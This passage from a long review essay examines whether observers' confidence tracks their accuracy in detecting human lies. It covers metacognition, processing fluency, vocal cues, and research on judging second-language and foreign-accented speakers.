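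The paper also contains a second test of confidence with a p-value of .901, which would mean no link with accuracy. The two results are probably compatible, because Sweeney and Ceci's model let the link between confidence and accuracy vary with how long observers took to answer. The strong result describes observers who took the average time, 82 seconds. The other test appears to describe observers who took zero seconds, although no one answered that quickly. The link was 0.286 on the model's scale at the average time and grew by about 0.003 with each second, so at zero seconds it would be about 0.04, or practically nothing.

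A more serious problem is that the test combined easy clips with hard ones. Observers were barely better than chance on the silent clips, and they may naturally have felt less sure about people they couldn't hear. If so, their confidence would have varied with the format of the clip, and they might have had no idea which speakers within a format they had judged correctly. The students were also more accurate than the older adults (66% against 58%), so any difference in confidence between the age groups would also affect the overall link between confidence and accuracy. Comparing each observer's confident and hesitant verdicts within one format would show whether the confident ones were more accurate.

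Sweeney and Ceci suggest that people who lie without permission feel more guilt or anxiety, and that this emotion shows, making observers both more accurate and more certain. The emotion should then be visible in a face or a body, but observers who watched the clips without sound did worst, which is evidence against part of this explanation. The useful signs were more likely in the speakers' voices or in what they said.

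*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* found a correlation of .47 between confidence and accuracy, but this is much weaker evidence. The study had only 22 interviewers, and each questioned either only guilty or only innocent people about the theft of a wallet. The interviewers believed most of the people they questioned (64% of verdicts were "true"), so those with innocent suspects were 71% accurate and those with guilty suspects were 40% accurate. An interviewer's accuracy therefore depended heavily on which suspects she was given. The two groups of interviewers did not differ significantly in confidence, but with so few people, even a difference too small to be significant could have added to the correlation.

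### A more confident and less accurate group

In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, autistic adults were more confident than non-autistic adults in their lie judgments but less accurate. The 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic participants each watched one interview in which a woman either lied or told the truth about an argument she had witnessed. The autistic participants rated their confidence at 6.62 out of 10 on average and were right 47% of the time, compared with 5.34 and 58% for the non-autistic participants.

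The difference in accuracy came almost entirely from the lies. Autistic observers recognised 26% of them and non-autistic observers about 45%, while both groups recognised roughly 70% of the truths. However, there were only two liars, and another two might have produced a different gap. The difference in confidence is more reliable because it was large and appeared for both lies and truths. The researchers speculate that some autistic people learn explicit rules in childhood about what crossed arms or averted eyes mean, and that applying these rules could make them more certain.

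Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts either. This adds little to the case against Smith and Leach, because the experiment collected only one verdict from each of 394 people. Even if people had rated their confidence as well as possible and been right 54% of the time, the experiment would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference, and their overall accuracy was only 52%.

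### Confidence as a hidden signal

Low confidence might still help someone other than the observer. In the 1997 meta-analysis, observers were more confident when they judged truths than when they judged lies. Perhaps people sense that something is wrong with a lie even when they believe it. If so, an employer could learn something from an interviewer who believes a candidate but reports feeling uneasy without knowing why.

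Some of that difference would arise even if observers sensed nothing beyond what their verdicts reflect. In Bond and DePaulo's compilation, observers called 61% of truths and 53% of lies true. If people were ten points more confident whenever they said "true", their average confidence would be 0.8 points higher for truths than for lies, because more truths get a "true" verdict. In that case, someone who already knew the verdict would learn nothing more from the observer's confidence.

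Several later experiments found no such difference in confidence between lies and truths. Curci and colleagues' observers had an average confidence of 6.93 out of 10 for lies and 6.90 for truths. *Power and lie detection* also reports no difference. In the autism experiment, average confidence was, if anything, higher for lies (6.20) than for truths (5.79).

Curci and colleagues' figures also limit how useful observers' confidence could be for telling lies from truths. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference, confidence ratings are only 0.23 points higher for truths than for lies. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about two points, someone who sorted statements by the observers' confidence alone would be right about 52% of the time at best.

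Researchers have tried many hidden signals besides confidence. In indirect lie detection, observers rate something other than honesty, such as how hard the speaker seems to be thinking, and the researcher checks whether the ratings differ between lies and truths. Sporer and Ulatowska distinguish this from unconscious lie detection, in which the researcher disrupts observers' deliberate thinking, usually by giving them another task. In a third method, the researcher times observers' reactions to photographs of speakers they have just watched.

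Supporters of the unconscious approach argue that deliberate thinking can handle only a few cues and brings in stereotypes about liars, while unconscious thought can combine many cues at once. There is a simpler explanation for the results with indirect questions. Asking whether the speaker is thinking hard directs the observer's attention to one of the few cues that are of some use, so the observer doesn't need any unconscious knowledge of who is lying.

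Levine doubts that either method has any value. The psychologists Street and Vadillo see unconscious lie detection as part of psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers repeated earlier experiments and failed to reproduce many published findings, including several about unconscious thought. Sporer and Ulatowska think it is too soon to give up, mainly because the studies differ so much in method, but they concede a lot to the critics. Their review lists only 12 experiments on unconscious lie detection, with mixed results, and almost none of those based on the theory of unconscious thought offered independent evidence that unconscious processes were at work. Many studies of both kinds used just eight or ten clips.

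They also point out that a difference in ratings is not a method for catching liars. Someone still has to turn the ratings into verdicts, and researchers rarely test whether observers can do so. In the autism experiment, the truthful women spoke for about twice as long as the liars and gave about twice as much information. Observers rated the true accounts at 6.54 out of 10 for detail and the false ones at 4.52. Classing every account rated above 5.5 as true and the rest as false would have been right about three-quarters of the time, but the observers' own verdicts were right 52% of the time.

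That comparison makes the indirect measure look better than it is, since it rests on four interviews and a cut-off chosen after the fact. It does show that people can consciously notice a useful difference and then fail to act on it, which can be explained without a theory of unconscious detection. Indirect ratings also don't always pick up more than direct questions do. In *Power and lie detection*, giving observers a sense of power improved their direct judgments of honesty but not their indirect ones.

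### Why confidence works better for eyewitnesses

Witnesses who pick someone out of a police line-up often do know how far to trust their judgment. Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, compared several confidence scales on two line-ups, one much harder than the other. High confidence went with high accuracy on every scale, even one with only two options, "highly confident" and "somewhat confident". This applies to a witness's first identification, before anything else can change how sure they feel.

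Eyewitness researchers had a dispute about measures similar to the one Smith and Leach started. *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship* recounts how researchers used to correlate confidence with whether the identification was right or wrong, until Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that this correlation gives a poor estimate of the relationship and proposed measuring calibration instead. The example is encouraging for Smith and Leach, but better measures can only reveal a link that exists. A witness who had a good look at a face can feel how well the line-up matches their memory, while people watching a stranger in a one-minute clip have nothing comparable to judge by.

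Witnesses with poor evidence can resemble lie-detection observers. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* reports that confidence and accuracy correspond well in line-ups run under "pristine" conditions, but that several studies have found this does not hold when the witness saw the event badly, while others have found that it does. In its experiment, witnesses were fairly well calibrated overall, but most chose a medium level of confidence, and their confidence barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones. Someone who always says "60% sure" and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of their identifications to believe.

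Witnesses also differ in how much they saw. One may have stood next to a robber in daylight while another glimpsed him from across the street, and their confidence can reflect that difference. Observers in a lie-detection experiment, however, watch similar clips under the same conditions, and almost all of the clips are hard to judge.

Comparisons between people show a similar but smaller contrast. The Confidence Database is a public collection of experiments, mostly on perception and memory, in which people rated their confidence. Across 213 of its datasets, the correlation between people's average confidence and their average accuracy had a mean of .22, compared with .04 for lie detection. Part of the gap reflects test length. People in the database made about 500 judgments each on average, which measures accuracy far more reliably than the 16 clips in a typical lie-detection experiment.

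The correlation also depended on the kind of task. It was .35 for memory but only .13 for perception, such as judging which way a pattern of dots is moving. It was also lower when people rated their confidence on a continuous scale (.08) than when they chose from a few fixed levels (.26). So even in tasks with plenty of evidence and hundreds of judgments, confident people are often only slightly more accurate than hesitant ones. If two friends disagree about whether they have met someone before, there is some reason to side with the more confident one, but there is almost no reason to do so if they disagree about whether that person is lying.

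## Where the feeling of certainty comes from

An observer who feels sure that a speaker is lying usually cannot check. Most researchers in metacognition, the study of how people judge their own knowledge, think that people infer how sure to be from how it felt to make the judgment. A judgment feels right when it comes quickly and little seems to contradict it. Anything that makes judging easier or harder could therefore change confidence, even if it has nothing to do with whether the speaker is lying.

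### Confidence as an inference

An older theory held that people can sense the strength of their own knowledge directly. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, tested this in four experiments in which people studied pairs of words and predicted what they would later recall. Repeating a pair or showing it for longer improved recall more than it raised the predictions. If people could read off the strength of a memory, the two should have risen together. Koriat's alternative, the cue-utilization account, is that people judge their knowledge from indirect signs, such as how hard the material is or how easily an answer comes to mind. (The "cues" in the name are signs of one's own knowledge, not signs of lying.)

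People can also neglect things they plainly know. In one experiment that Koriat (2012) describes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, people predicted they would remember about the same amount whether they expected a test immediately, after a week or after a year. In another, people who had to list four reasons for an answer were less confident in it than people who listed only one. The difficulty of finding four reasons seems to have affected their confidence more than the reasons themselves did.

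Koriat's self-consistency model explains how confident people feel when choosing between two answers. Several considerations come to mind, and the person picks the answer that most of them support. The more the considerations agree, the more confident the person feels. People sense this agreement mainly from how quickly they decide and how little conflict they feel. Agreement is a good sign that the person would give the same answer again, but that answer can still be wrong. Koriat thinks this is why people tend to be overconfident.

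The best evidence for the model comes from experiments in which Koriat gave people pairs of opposites in languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". Their answers were right 54% of the time when they called them wild guesses and 66% when they thought them reasonably likely to be right. In a later experiment, Koriat added many pairs on which most people guess wrong, and for those pairs people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Confidence had followed the popular answer, which was usually correct in the first experiment. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same reversal with general-knowledge questions.

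If the model also holds for lie judgments, it explains how observers can feel sure while being right only slightly more often than chance. Suppose each observer draws seven considerations about a nervous but honest man, and 70% of the available considerations favour "lie". About 87% of observers will find a majority for "lie", with an average of 5.2 of their seven considerations supporting that judgment. The 13% who correctly believe him will have an average of only 4.3 supporting theirs, so the observers who are wrong will on average feel surer than those who are right.

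Now suppose that appearances are accurate for 55% of speakers and misleading for the other 45%, and that in both cases each of the seven considerations has a 70% chance of matching the speaker's appearance. Observers will be right about 54% of the time overall, 52% when only four of the seven considerations agree, and 55% when all seven do. A unanimous verdict should feel much more certain than a narrow one, but it is only about three percentage points more accurate.

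Koriat also found that confidence rises with the amount of information that comes to mind, whichever answer it supports. A visible face gives observers a lot to consider, including eye contact, a familiar but uninformative cue. If Koriat's finding applies to judging lies, seeing someone's eyes should make observers more confident without making them more accurate, and they should feel less sure when an avatar hides the person's eyes. Teaching people to look for more cues could raise confidence in the same way.

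### Ease of processing

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in and interpret a message. It can be informative, because a muddled argument is harder to follow than a logical one. But as Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, people notice difficulty without realising where it comes from, and they usually attribute it to the content. Schwarz (2021) reports that even furrowing one's brow makes tasks such as recognising names seem harder.

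In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied the colour of print. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read against the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

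The well-known effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may also not be robust. Aktepe and Heck (2025) reached this conclusion in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* after combining the results of their two online studies with the published studies. In their own studies, people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the contrast did change how easy the statements were to process, but it had no effect on whether people thought they were true.

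Sound quality seems to have a larger effect, and on judgments closer to those employers and jurors make. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people identical conference talks or radio interviews with scientists in good or poor sound. According to USC Today, 97 people in the first experiment each watched one clear and one degraded clip of a talk on physics or engineering. They rated the talk worse and the speaker less intelligent and less likeable when the sound was poor.

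Bild and colleagues did the same with witnesses. They asked 195 people to imagine that they were jurors and played them two children's accounts of everyday events, one with an added echo and one with enhanced sound. Ratings of how easy the child was to understand fell from 4.07 out of 5 with the enhanced sound to 2.01 with the echo, or about two standard deviations. Ratings of the child's credibility, reliability and trustworthiness fell by only 0.32 standard deviations, although the effect on trust was larger (0.55) in a later experiment with adult witnesses.

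Poor sound may also take away information. A few volunteers had transcribed the echoing recordings accurately, pausing as they went, but in a second experiment people who heard them once remembered fewer of the key facts. To test whether ease of listening alone changes judgments, Bild and colleagues held memory constant in their third experiment. People still gave poorly recorded evidence less weight when they judged whether a defendant was guilty.

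In both of these studies, each person heard both good and bad sound, so the contrast may have made the bad recording seem worse. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, avoided this problem. According to Michigan Public (2025), hundreds of people each heard one recording, either clear or tinny, of someone interviewing for a job or submitting an insurance claim, for example. Sound quality still biased what listeners thought of the speaker.

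### Believing a statement and trusting one's own verdict

These experiments all measured what people thought of a statement or a speaker. The best-known evidence that ease also makes people more confident in their own answers has held up poorly. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read typeface solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. Alter and colleagues argued that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem, lose confidence in their first answer and think again.

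Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, the average score was 1.43 with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The original result came entirely from one problem, which only four of the 20 students with normal type solved. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the original comparison group probably did badly by chance.

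A later paper, *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020), also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts, whether or not people were good with numbers. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also failed to reproduce a companion experiment on logical arguments. These results give employers little reason to expect that making an interview harder to follow will make interviewers think more carefully.

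The hard-to-read type may not even have lowered confidence. Thompson and colleagues, who ran three of the repeat experiments, found no evidence that it made people less sure of their answers. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* cites research suggesting that confidence depends instead on how quickly and easily the answer itself comes to mind. An observer might struggle to follow a muffled speaker but still decide at once that he is lying, in which case the muffled sound need not make the observer any less certain.

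Difficulty following a speaker can raise or lower an observer's confidence in a "lie" verdict, depending on how the observer interprets it. If an echo makes the speaker hard to follow, an observer who takes this as a sign that the story is doubtful will say "lie" more often and may feel surer when saying it. An observer who takes it as a sign that the judgment is hard will be less sure of either verdict. Researchers can distinguish these effects by reporting confidence separately for "lie" and "true" verdicts. A small fall in average confidence would not show that observers found the judgment harder, because people tend to be surer of "true" verdicts, and an echo that only made those verdicts rarer would also lower the average.

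A shift towards "lie" would also change who suffers from mistakes. If an echo cut the share of "true" verdicts from the usual 57% to 50%, observers would catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths. Accuracy would stay the same in a laboratory where half of the statements are lies. If only one statement in ten were a lie, accuracy would fall from 60% to 54%, and observers would disbelieve about 41 of every 90 honest statements instead of 35.

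### How sure the speaker sounds

Speakers can also be hard to believe because they sound unsure of themselves. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, looked for the vocal qualities that create this impression. They randomly altered the pitch, loudness and speed of recorded made-up words. Twenty French-speaking listeners heard 880 pairs and chose which voice in each pair sounded more dishonest. In another session a week earlier or later, they chose which voice sounded more certain. After each choice, they rated their confidence in it.

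Listeners used nearly the same vocal pattern to judge certainty and honesty. Speakers seemed doubtful or dishonest if their pitch rose towards the end, they spoke more slowly and they put less force into the start of each syllable. An honest person who hesitates while trying to remember something could therefore sound dishonest.

Listeners' confidence was a better guide when they judged speakers' certainty than when they judged their honesty. Goupil and colleagues measured how much more closely listeners' choices followed the sound of the voices when they felt confident than when they did not. This metacognitive sensitivity was 0.28 for certainty and 0.07 for honesty. Choices about honesty also followed the sound less closely overall, which could explain the gap. After the researchers corrected for this, the scores were 1.3 and 0.66, and the difference was no longer significant. However,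 only 16 people gave usable confidence ratings, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Goupil and colleagues also write that listeners were less confident about honesty than about certainty, but the average they report is higher for honesty (64.1) than for certainty (60.3).

Made-up words cannot be lies, so these scores can show only whether confidence follows a listener's own idea of what dishonesty sounds like, not whether listeners can tell when they have caught a liar. On the first question, the experiment supports Koriat. Without telling the listeners, Goupil and colleagues played a tenth of the pairs twice. In the honesty task, listeners made the same choice both times for 66% of these pairs, and they were 0.28 standard deviations more confident about those than about the pairs on which they changed their minds. Their confidence reflected how repeatable their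 judgments were, even though the task had no correct answers.

In a second experiment, Goupil and colleagues told one group of listeners that the voices came from people answering questions of varying difficulty. They told another group that the voices came from poker players who might be bluffing, so a steady voice could belong to an honest player or a good bluffer. The first group agreed about which voices sounded certain, but the poker group agreed less about who was lying.

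### How much the observer has heard

Hearing more of a statement gives an observer more evidence, which could raise both accuracy and confidence. In *Observers' decision moment in deception detection experiments*, Masip, Garrido and Herrero (2006) studied when observers make up their minds. They showed 24 students a film about the theft of a briefcase, then recorded them answering three questions about it, once truthfully and once with lies. Each answer lasted about 50 seconds. Fifty-four observers then watched 12 of these interviews. For each one, they reported whether they thought the student was lying, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether they had decided during the first, second or third answer.

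Observers who decided later tended to be less confident (a correlation of −.25, just short of statistical significance). The link was stronger for lies (−.33) than for truths (−.15). Late deciders also said "true" less often, but their overall accuracy, which averaged 54%, was no different (−.01).

Observers who decided late were less certain than those who decided early. All of them watched all three answers before writing anything down, so the late deciders had taken longer to reach a verdict but had not heard more. This fits Koriat's view that slow decisions feel less certain. However, the comparison is between hesitant people and decisive ones, so it does not show that the same person is less sure after a slow decision.

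An experiment by Granhag and Strömwall (2001), which Masip and colleagues summarise, is a better test of the effect of how much an observer has heard. Observers judged each speaker after one interview and again after two more. They were more confident and more accurate the second time. The extra interviews seem to have provided useful information, though some of the added confidence may have come from considering the same question twice.

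### Two theories about strangers

Two theories from communication research also predict that unfamiliar conditions will unsettle observers, for reasons mostly unrelated to ease. Neither was originally about lie detection, so using them to predict confidence requires some extrapolation.

Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed Uncertainty Reduction Theory in 1975 to explain what strangers do when they first meet. Strangers want to predict and explain each other's behaviour, so they talk, watch and ask questions until they can. On this theory, an observer's confidence should depend on how much they have learned about the speaker. Halving the length of a perfectly clear interview should lower confidence, while the fluency account predicts little change. Adding an echo that obscures none of the speech should make little difference on Berger and Calabrese's theory but lower confidence on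 the fluency account. The information does not have to be relevant to lying, so a few minutes of friendly conversation could make an interviewer surer of a candidate's honesty without making the judgement more accurate.

Judee Burgoon developed Expectancy Violations Theory from the late 1970s, at first to explain how people react when someone stands too close to them. When someone behaves unexpectedly, people pay more attention to that person and interpret the behaviour, more generously if they like or value the person. On this theory, a candidate who stares without blinking could arouse suspicion even if every word is clear. The effect should weaken once the behaviour becomes normal, so a candidate with a poor microphone should stand out if only one in ten has one, but not if they all do. On the fluency account, poor sound should hurt candidates in both cases, because their words are just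 as hard to follow.

Some fluency researchers also predict that ease of processing raises belief most when it is unexpected, for example when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Aktepe and Heck also tested this and found no effect.

Researchers could test the fluency account against its rivals by telling observers that a bad connection is causing the echo. If observers had been blaming the speaker's story for the difficulty, the explanation should restore some of their trust. They would learn nothing new about the speaker, so Uncertainty Reduction Theory gives no reason to expect a change. But Expectancy Violations Theory could also predict an increase in trust, because the speaker would no longer seem responsible for the odd sound. To separate that theory from the fluency account, researchers would also need to vary how common the echo is.

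### What a change in conditions should do

The table shows what should happen if observers base their confidence on ease and their accuracy depends on useful information.

| What changes | Example | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ease falls | An echo that leaves every word intelligible | Falls | Stays the same when half the statements are lies |
| Only useful information falls | A clear recording without the speaker's most detailed answers | Stays about the same | Falls |
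| Both fall | Sound so poor that words are lost | Falls | Falls |

Researchers have tested only parts of this on lie judgments. No participant in the experiments on print, typeface or sound quality had to catch a liar. Bild and colleagues' child witnesses, for instance, read from scripts, so there was no correct verdict. Granhag and Strömwall used real lies, but they varied the amount of information rather than how easy it was to follow. Sweeney and Ceci's observers had low accuracy on silent clips, which supports the prediction that losing useful information lowers accuracy.

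A direct test of the first row would present the same lies and truths in two versions, one clear and one harder to process but still fully intelligible, and record observers' verdicts and confidence for each. It would need thousands of judgments to detect a fall in accuracy. Studies of accents and avatars come closer to this test than studies of typefaces do, but an accent or avatar can also change what observers expect of a speaker and how much they can hear or see.

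## Judging people who speak a second language or have a foreign accent

Observers tend to believe someone less often when that person is speaking a second language. Researchers disagree about whether observers are also worse at telling such speakers' lies from their truths, and few have measured how confident the observers felt.

A second language is harder to study than an echo because it affects the speaker's behavior as well as the listener's effort. An observer who misjudges a second-language speaker may have struggled to follow the words, disliked the accent, or noticed real strain and misread it.

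### What a second language does to the speaker

A liar has to hold back the truth, invent something else and keep it consistent. Someone speaking a second language also has to search for words. If these tasks compete for the same attention, using a second language should make lying harder to do well than telling the truth, and observers should detect those lies more easily.

For *Investigating deception in second language speakers* (2018), Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues interviewed 52 people in English at a mock border control. Half were native speakers and half were foreign students with medium to high proficiency. In each group, half gave the details in their own passports and half gave a false identity they had just memorised. Non-native liars rated explaining their answers as harder than honest non-native speakers did (4.62 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale), while native liars and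 truth tellers did not differ significantly. But this was the only one of nine questions on which the effect of lying depended on whether the speaker was native, so it is modest evidence that lying and speaking a second language interfere with each other.

Akehurst and colleagues also describe an experiment by Duñabeitia and Costa (2015), in which people described pictures of animals truthfully or falsely. Lying and using a second language each widened people's pupils and made them take longer to speak, but lying in a second language had no extra effect beyond the two combined. Everyone had to use the same sentence pattern, which left liars little to invent, so lying in a real interview might be harder.

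Speaking a second language can also make an honest person look like a liar. The non-native speakers at the mock border felt more nervous than the native speakers (3.88 versus 2.77), whether or not they were lying. Anxious second-language speakers tend to avoid eye contact and fidget, which many people take as signs of lying. The psychologist Jacqueline Evans suggests in FIU News' *Non-native English speakers may be judged unfairly in interrogations* (2014) that they may also pause and tell less detailed stories.

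Detail is harder to interpret, because liars do tend to give less of it. *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* (Dando, Taylor and Sandham, 2023) reports interviews about missing money with 88 Indian students, in either Hindi (their first language) or English, and 48 British people, in English. Liars gave less detailed and less plausible accounts than truth tellers in both first-language and second-language interviews, so the signs of lying seem to be similar in a second language. An observer can still misjudge an honest second-language speaker by comparing them with a native speaker, who may find it easier to add detail.

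Second-language speakers may also sound less sure of themselves. In *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews with native and non-native eyewitnesses*, non-native witnesses were slightly less confident about the details they reported (83.5 out of 100 on average, versus 87.1 for native speakers). Both groups were more confident about correct details than incorrect ones, by a similar margin, so the non-native witnesses had as much insight into their own memories. If their voices convey this lower confidence, people could trust them less, since Goupil and colleagues' listeners used nearly the same vocal pattern to judge doubt and dishonesty.

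### Observers believe second-language speakers less often

Da Silva and Leach (2013), in *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers*, filmed 30 people lying or telling the truth about a transgression, some in their native English and some in English as a second language. The 51 students who judged the clips showed a truth bias towards native speakers but a lie bias (a tendency to say "lie" too often) towards second-language speakers.

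Other studies also found that observers were less inclined to believe non-native speakers, though not always biased towards thinking they were lying. In Leach and Silva's *Language Proficiency and Police Officers' Lie Detection Performance* (2013), 121 laypeople and police officers tended to believe native speakers, and the officers were no better at detecting lies than the laypeople. Evans and Michael's *Detecting Deception in Non-Native English Speakers* (2013) found in two samples that observers were biased towards thinking non-native speakers were lying. In Solodukhin's *The effect of target language proficiency on deception detection among undergraduate students*, 132 observers judged 56 native, advanced, intermediate and beginner speakers of English, and showed a truth bias only towards the native speakers. Akehurst and colleagues had 128 British students judge interviews from their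 mock border control. The students were biased towards believing native speakers but had no bias either way about non-native speakers.

This effect also occurs in writing, where there is no accent to hear. Volz (2018), in *Lie Detection in Written Statements by Nonnative and Native Speakers*, asked 100 native English speakers to read true and invented accounts of job experience. They believed native writers more often than non-native ones. The published version of the study, *Why don't you believe me?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2019), reports that differences in wording partly explained this gap. Non-native speakers can therefore lose credibility in a written job application.

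### Whether observers are worse at detecting their lies

A shift in bias can easily look like a change in accuracy. Suppose that half of all statements are lies, and that observers believe 57% of native speakers and 45% of second-language speakers, with the usual d' of 0.20 for both. They would recognise 59% of lies by second-language speakers and 47% of lies by native speakers, but 49% of truths by second-language speakers and 61% of truths by native speakers. Overall accuracy would be 54% for both groups. A researcher who looked only at lies would conclude that observers judge second-language speakers more accurately, and one who looked only at truths would conclude the opposite.

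Volz's readers were more often right about true statements when the writer was a native speaker, and about false ones when the writer was not. Volz concluded that bias explained only part of readers' higher accuracy on native speakers' true statements. In the published version, readers were less accurate overall about messages from non-native speakers.

Leach, Snellings and Gazaille (2017) studied whether the observer's own language matters in *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non-native Speakers' Deception*, with 284 observers, some of them non-native speakers. Evans, Pimentel and colleagues (2017) studied whether a speaker's very weak English helps or hinders detection, in an experiment summarised by CONCEPT Professional Training's *Lie Detection is More Effective When Speakers Provide Statements in their Non-native Language*. The table compares these results with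 the others.

| Study | Speakers | For whom observers were better at telling lies from truths |
|---|---|---|
| Leach and Silva | Native and second-language speakers describing an event | Native speakers |
| Evans and Michael | Native and non-native speakers | No difference |
| Solodukhin | Four levels, from native to beginner | Everyone except beginners |
| Leach and colleagues | Native and non-native speakers, on whether they had cheated in a test | Native speakers |
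| Evans, Pimentel and colleagues | Four levels, from fluent to lowest proficiency, on their lives and opinions | The lowest level |
| Akehurst and colleagues | 24 native and 24 non-native speakers at a mock border | Native speakers |
| Volz and colleagues | Native and non-native writers on job experience | Native writers |

Most of these results favour native speakers, but they are not all independent. Leach and colleagues reused the clips from Da Silva and Leach, according to *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, a thesis about the same 284 observers. Anything unusual about those speakers would therefore affect both studies.

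Leach and colleagues suggest that observers detect lies better in native speakers because native speech is easier to process. Their own data give this explanation only limited support. If ease of processing were decisive, observers with weaker English should have done worse than those with stronger English, but both groups were equally good at telling lies from truths. Observers with weaker English may have found foreign accents easier to follow than native observers did, which would partly make up for their disadvantage. A change in the speakers' behaviour could also explain the result, and it would be consistent with both groups doing equally well.

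It is unclear how observers' own proficiency affects their bias. According to the published article, more proficient observers believed the speakers more, but according to the thesis, less proficient observers did. One of these accounts must be wrong, so neither is a sound basis for choosing interviewers.

### How the voice misled observers at the mock border

Akehurst and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of accent. They presented each interview as video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a transcript. Each observer judged 12 interviews in a single format, either all with native speakers or all with non-native speakers.

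When observers could hear the voices, they were much worse at judging non-native speakers than native speakers. With picture and sound, d' was 0.26 for native speakers and −0.49 for non-native speakers, and with sound alone it was 0.21 and −0.56. For an unbiased observer, these figures would mean about 55% accuracy with native speakers and 40% with non-native speakers. In silent clips and transcripts, whether the speaker was native made no significant difference.

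General distrust of accents cannot explain a d' below zero, because it would apply equally to liars and truth tellers. The honest non-native speakers must have sounded more suspicious than the non-native liars. This may be because different people told the lies and the truths, and a few of the 12 honest speakers had stronger accents or more hesitant voices. Another set of 24 speakers might have produced a d' near zero, or a positive one. The result shows that voices can badly mislead observers, but it does not show that foreign accents usually push accuracy below chance.

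### Why weak English helped in one study and hurt in another

Solodukhin's observers were worst at judging beginners, whereas those in the study by Evans, Pimentel and colleagues were best at judging the speakers with the weakest English. This is the sharpest conflict among the studies.

Bias alone cannot explain the second result. Evans, Pimentel and colleagues asked observers to rate how likely each speaker was to be lying or telling the truth. True statements received similar ratings at every level of English, but observers rated lies by the weakest speakers as more suspicious than other lies. General distrust of weak speakers would have made observers more suspicious of their true statements too. We would expect this result if speaking and lying compete for attention, and an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues (2013) is consistent with that explanation. In that experiment, observers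 thought liars with weak English were thinking harder than truth tellers with weak English, but saw no such difference among native speakers.

However, observers in the 2017 experiment did significantly worse than chance when judging the fluent and medium groups. They may therefore have seemed better at judging speakers with weak English partly because the more fluent speakers happened to give misleading impressions. Akehurst and colleagues also criticise the experiment because the speakers talked about their lives and opinions, so nobody could be sure that a "true" statement was entirely true. At the mock border, by contrast, the researchers checked honest speakers' answers against their passports.

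The studies' proficiency groups may not have matched either. Evans, Pimentel and colleagues put people who had started learning English between the ages of 6 and 12 in their second-highest group. Akehurst and colleagues' non-native speakers had started formal lessons at 11 or later, yet the researchers considered their proficiency medium to high. A "beginner" in one study and a "lowest-proficiency" speaker in another could have very different abilities. Perhaps observers can catch liars who are struggling to speak, but lose this advantage when the speaker's English is so limited that even true statements are fragmented.

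The type of lie may also matter, because reciting a memorised date of birth takes little invention in any language. But Evans, Pimentel and colleagues found no important difference between statements about speakers' lives and statements about their opinions. Differences between individual speakers seem at least as likely to explain the conflicting results, since Solodukhin had an average of only 14 speakers at each level, including both liars and truth tellers.

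### Judging a language the observer does not understand

If language were the main source of evidence, observers who do not understand the language should do much worse than native listeners. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports two studies that at first seem to fit this prediction. In the first, 123 Australian students who did not speak fluent German judged 12 recordings of German speakers and were right 45.4% of the time. In the second, 117 German speakers judged similar recordings and were right 55.7% of the time. The Australians judged 49% of the recordings to be true, and the Germans 55%.

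But only three of the 18 recordings that all the Germans judged were among the 12 the Australians judged. More than four-fifths of observers misjudged some recordings, while only about a tenth misjudged others. A rough calculation that allows for this variation gives a range from about 4 points in the Australians' favour to about 25 in the Germans', so the choice of recordings could explain the whole ten-point difference in accuracy.

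The silent clips also suggest that the Australians happened to get recordings that were harder to judge. They were right about 46.5% of the silent clips, close to their 45.5% for sound alone and 44.1% for picture and sound. Not understanding German cannot be much of a handicap without sound. A fair test would show both groups the same recordings.

### Whether people believe facts less in a foreign accent

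In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) asked people to judge the truth of trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep", rather than whether the speaker was lying. People rated the statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. The speakers were only reciting statements that a native speaker had provided, so listeners had no reason to doubt the speakers' knowledge or honesty. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners had mistaken the difficulty of understanding the accent for a sign that the statement was false.

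They also made some listeners aware of the difficulty, much like telling observers that a bad connection is causing an echo. These listeners corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one, so a warning might help an interviewer least with the candidates who are hardest to understand.

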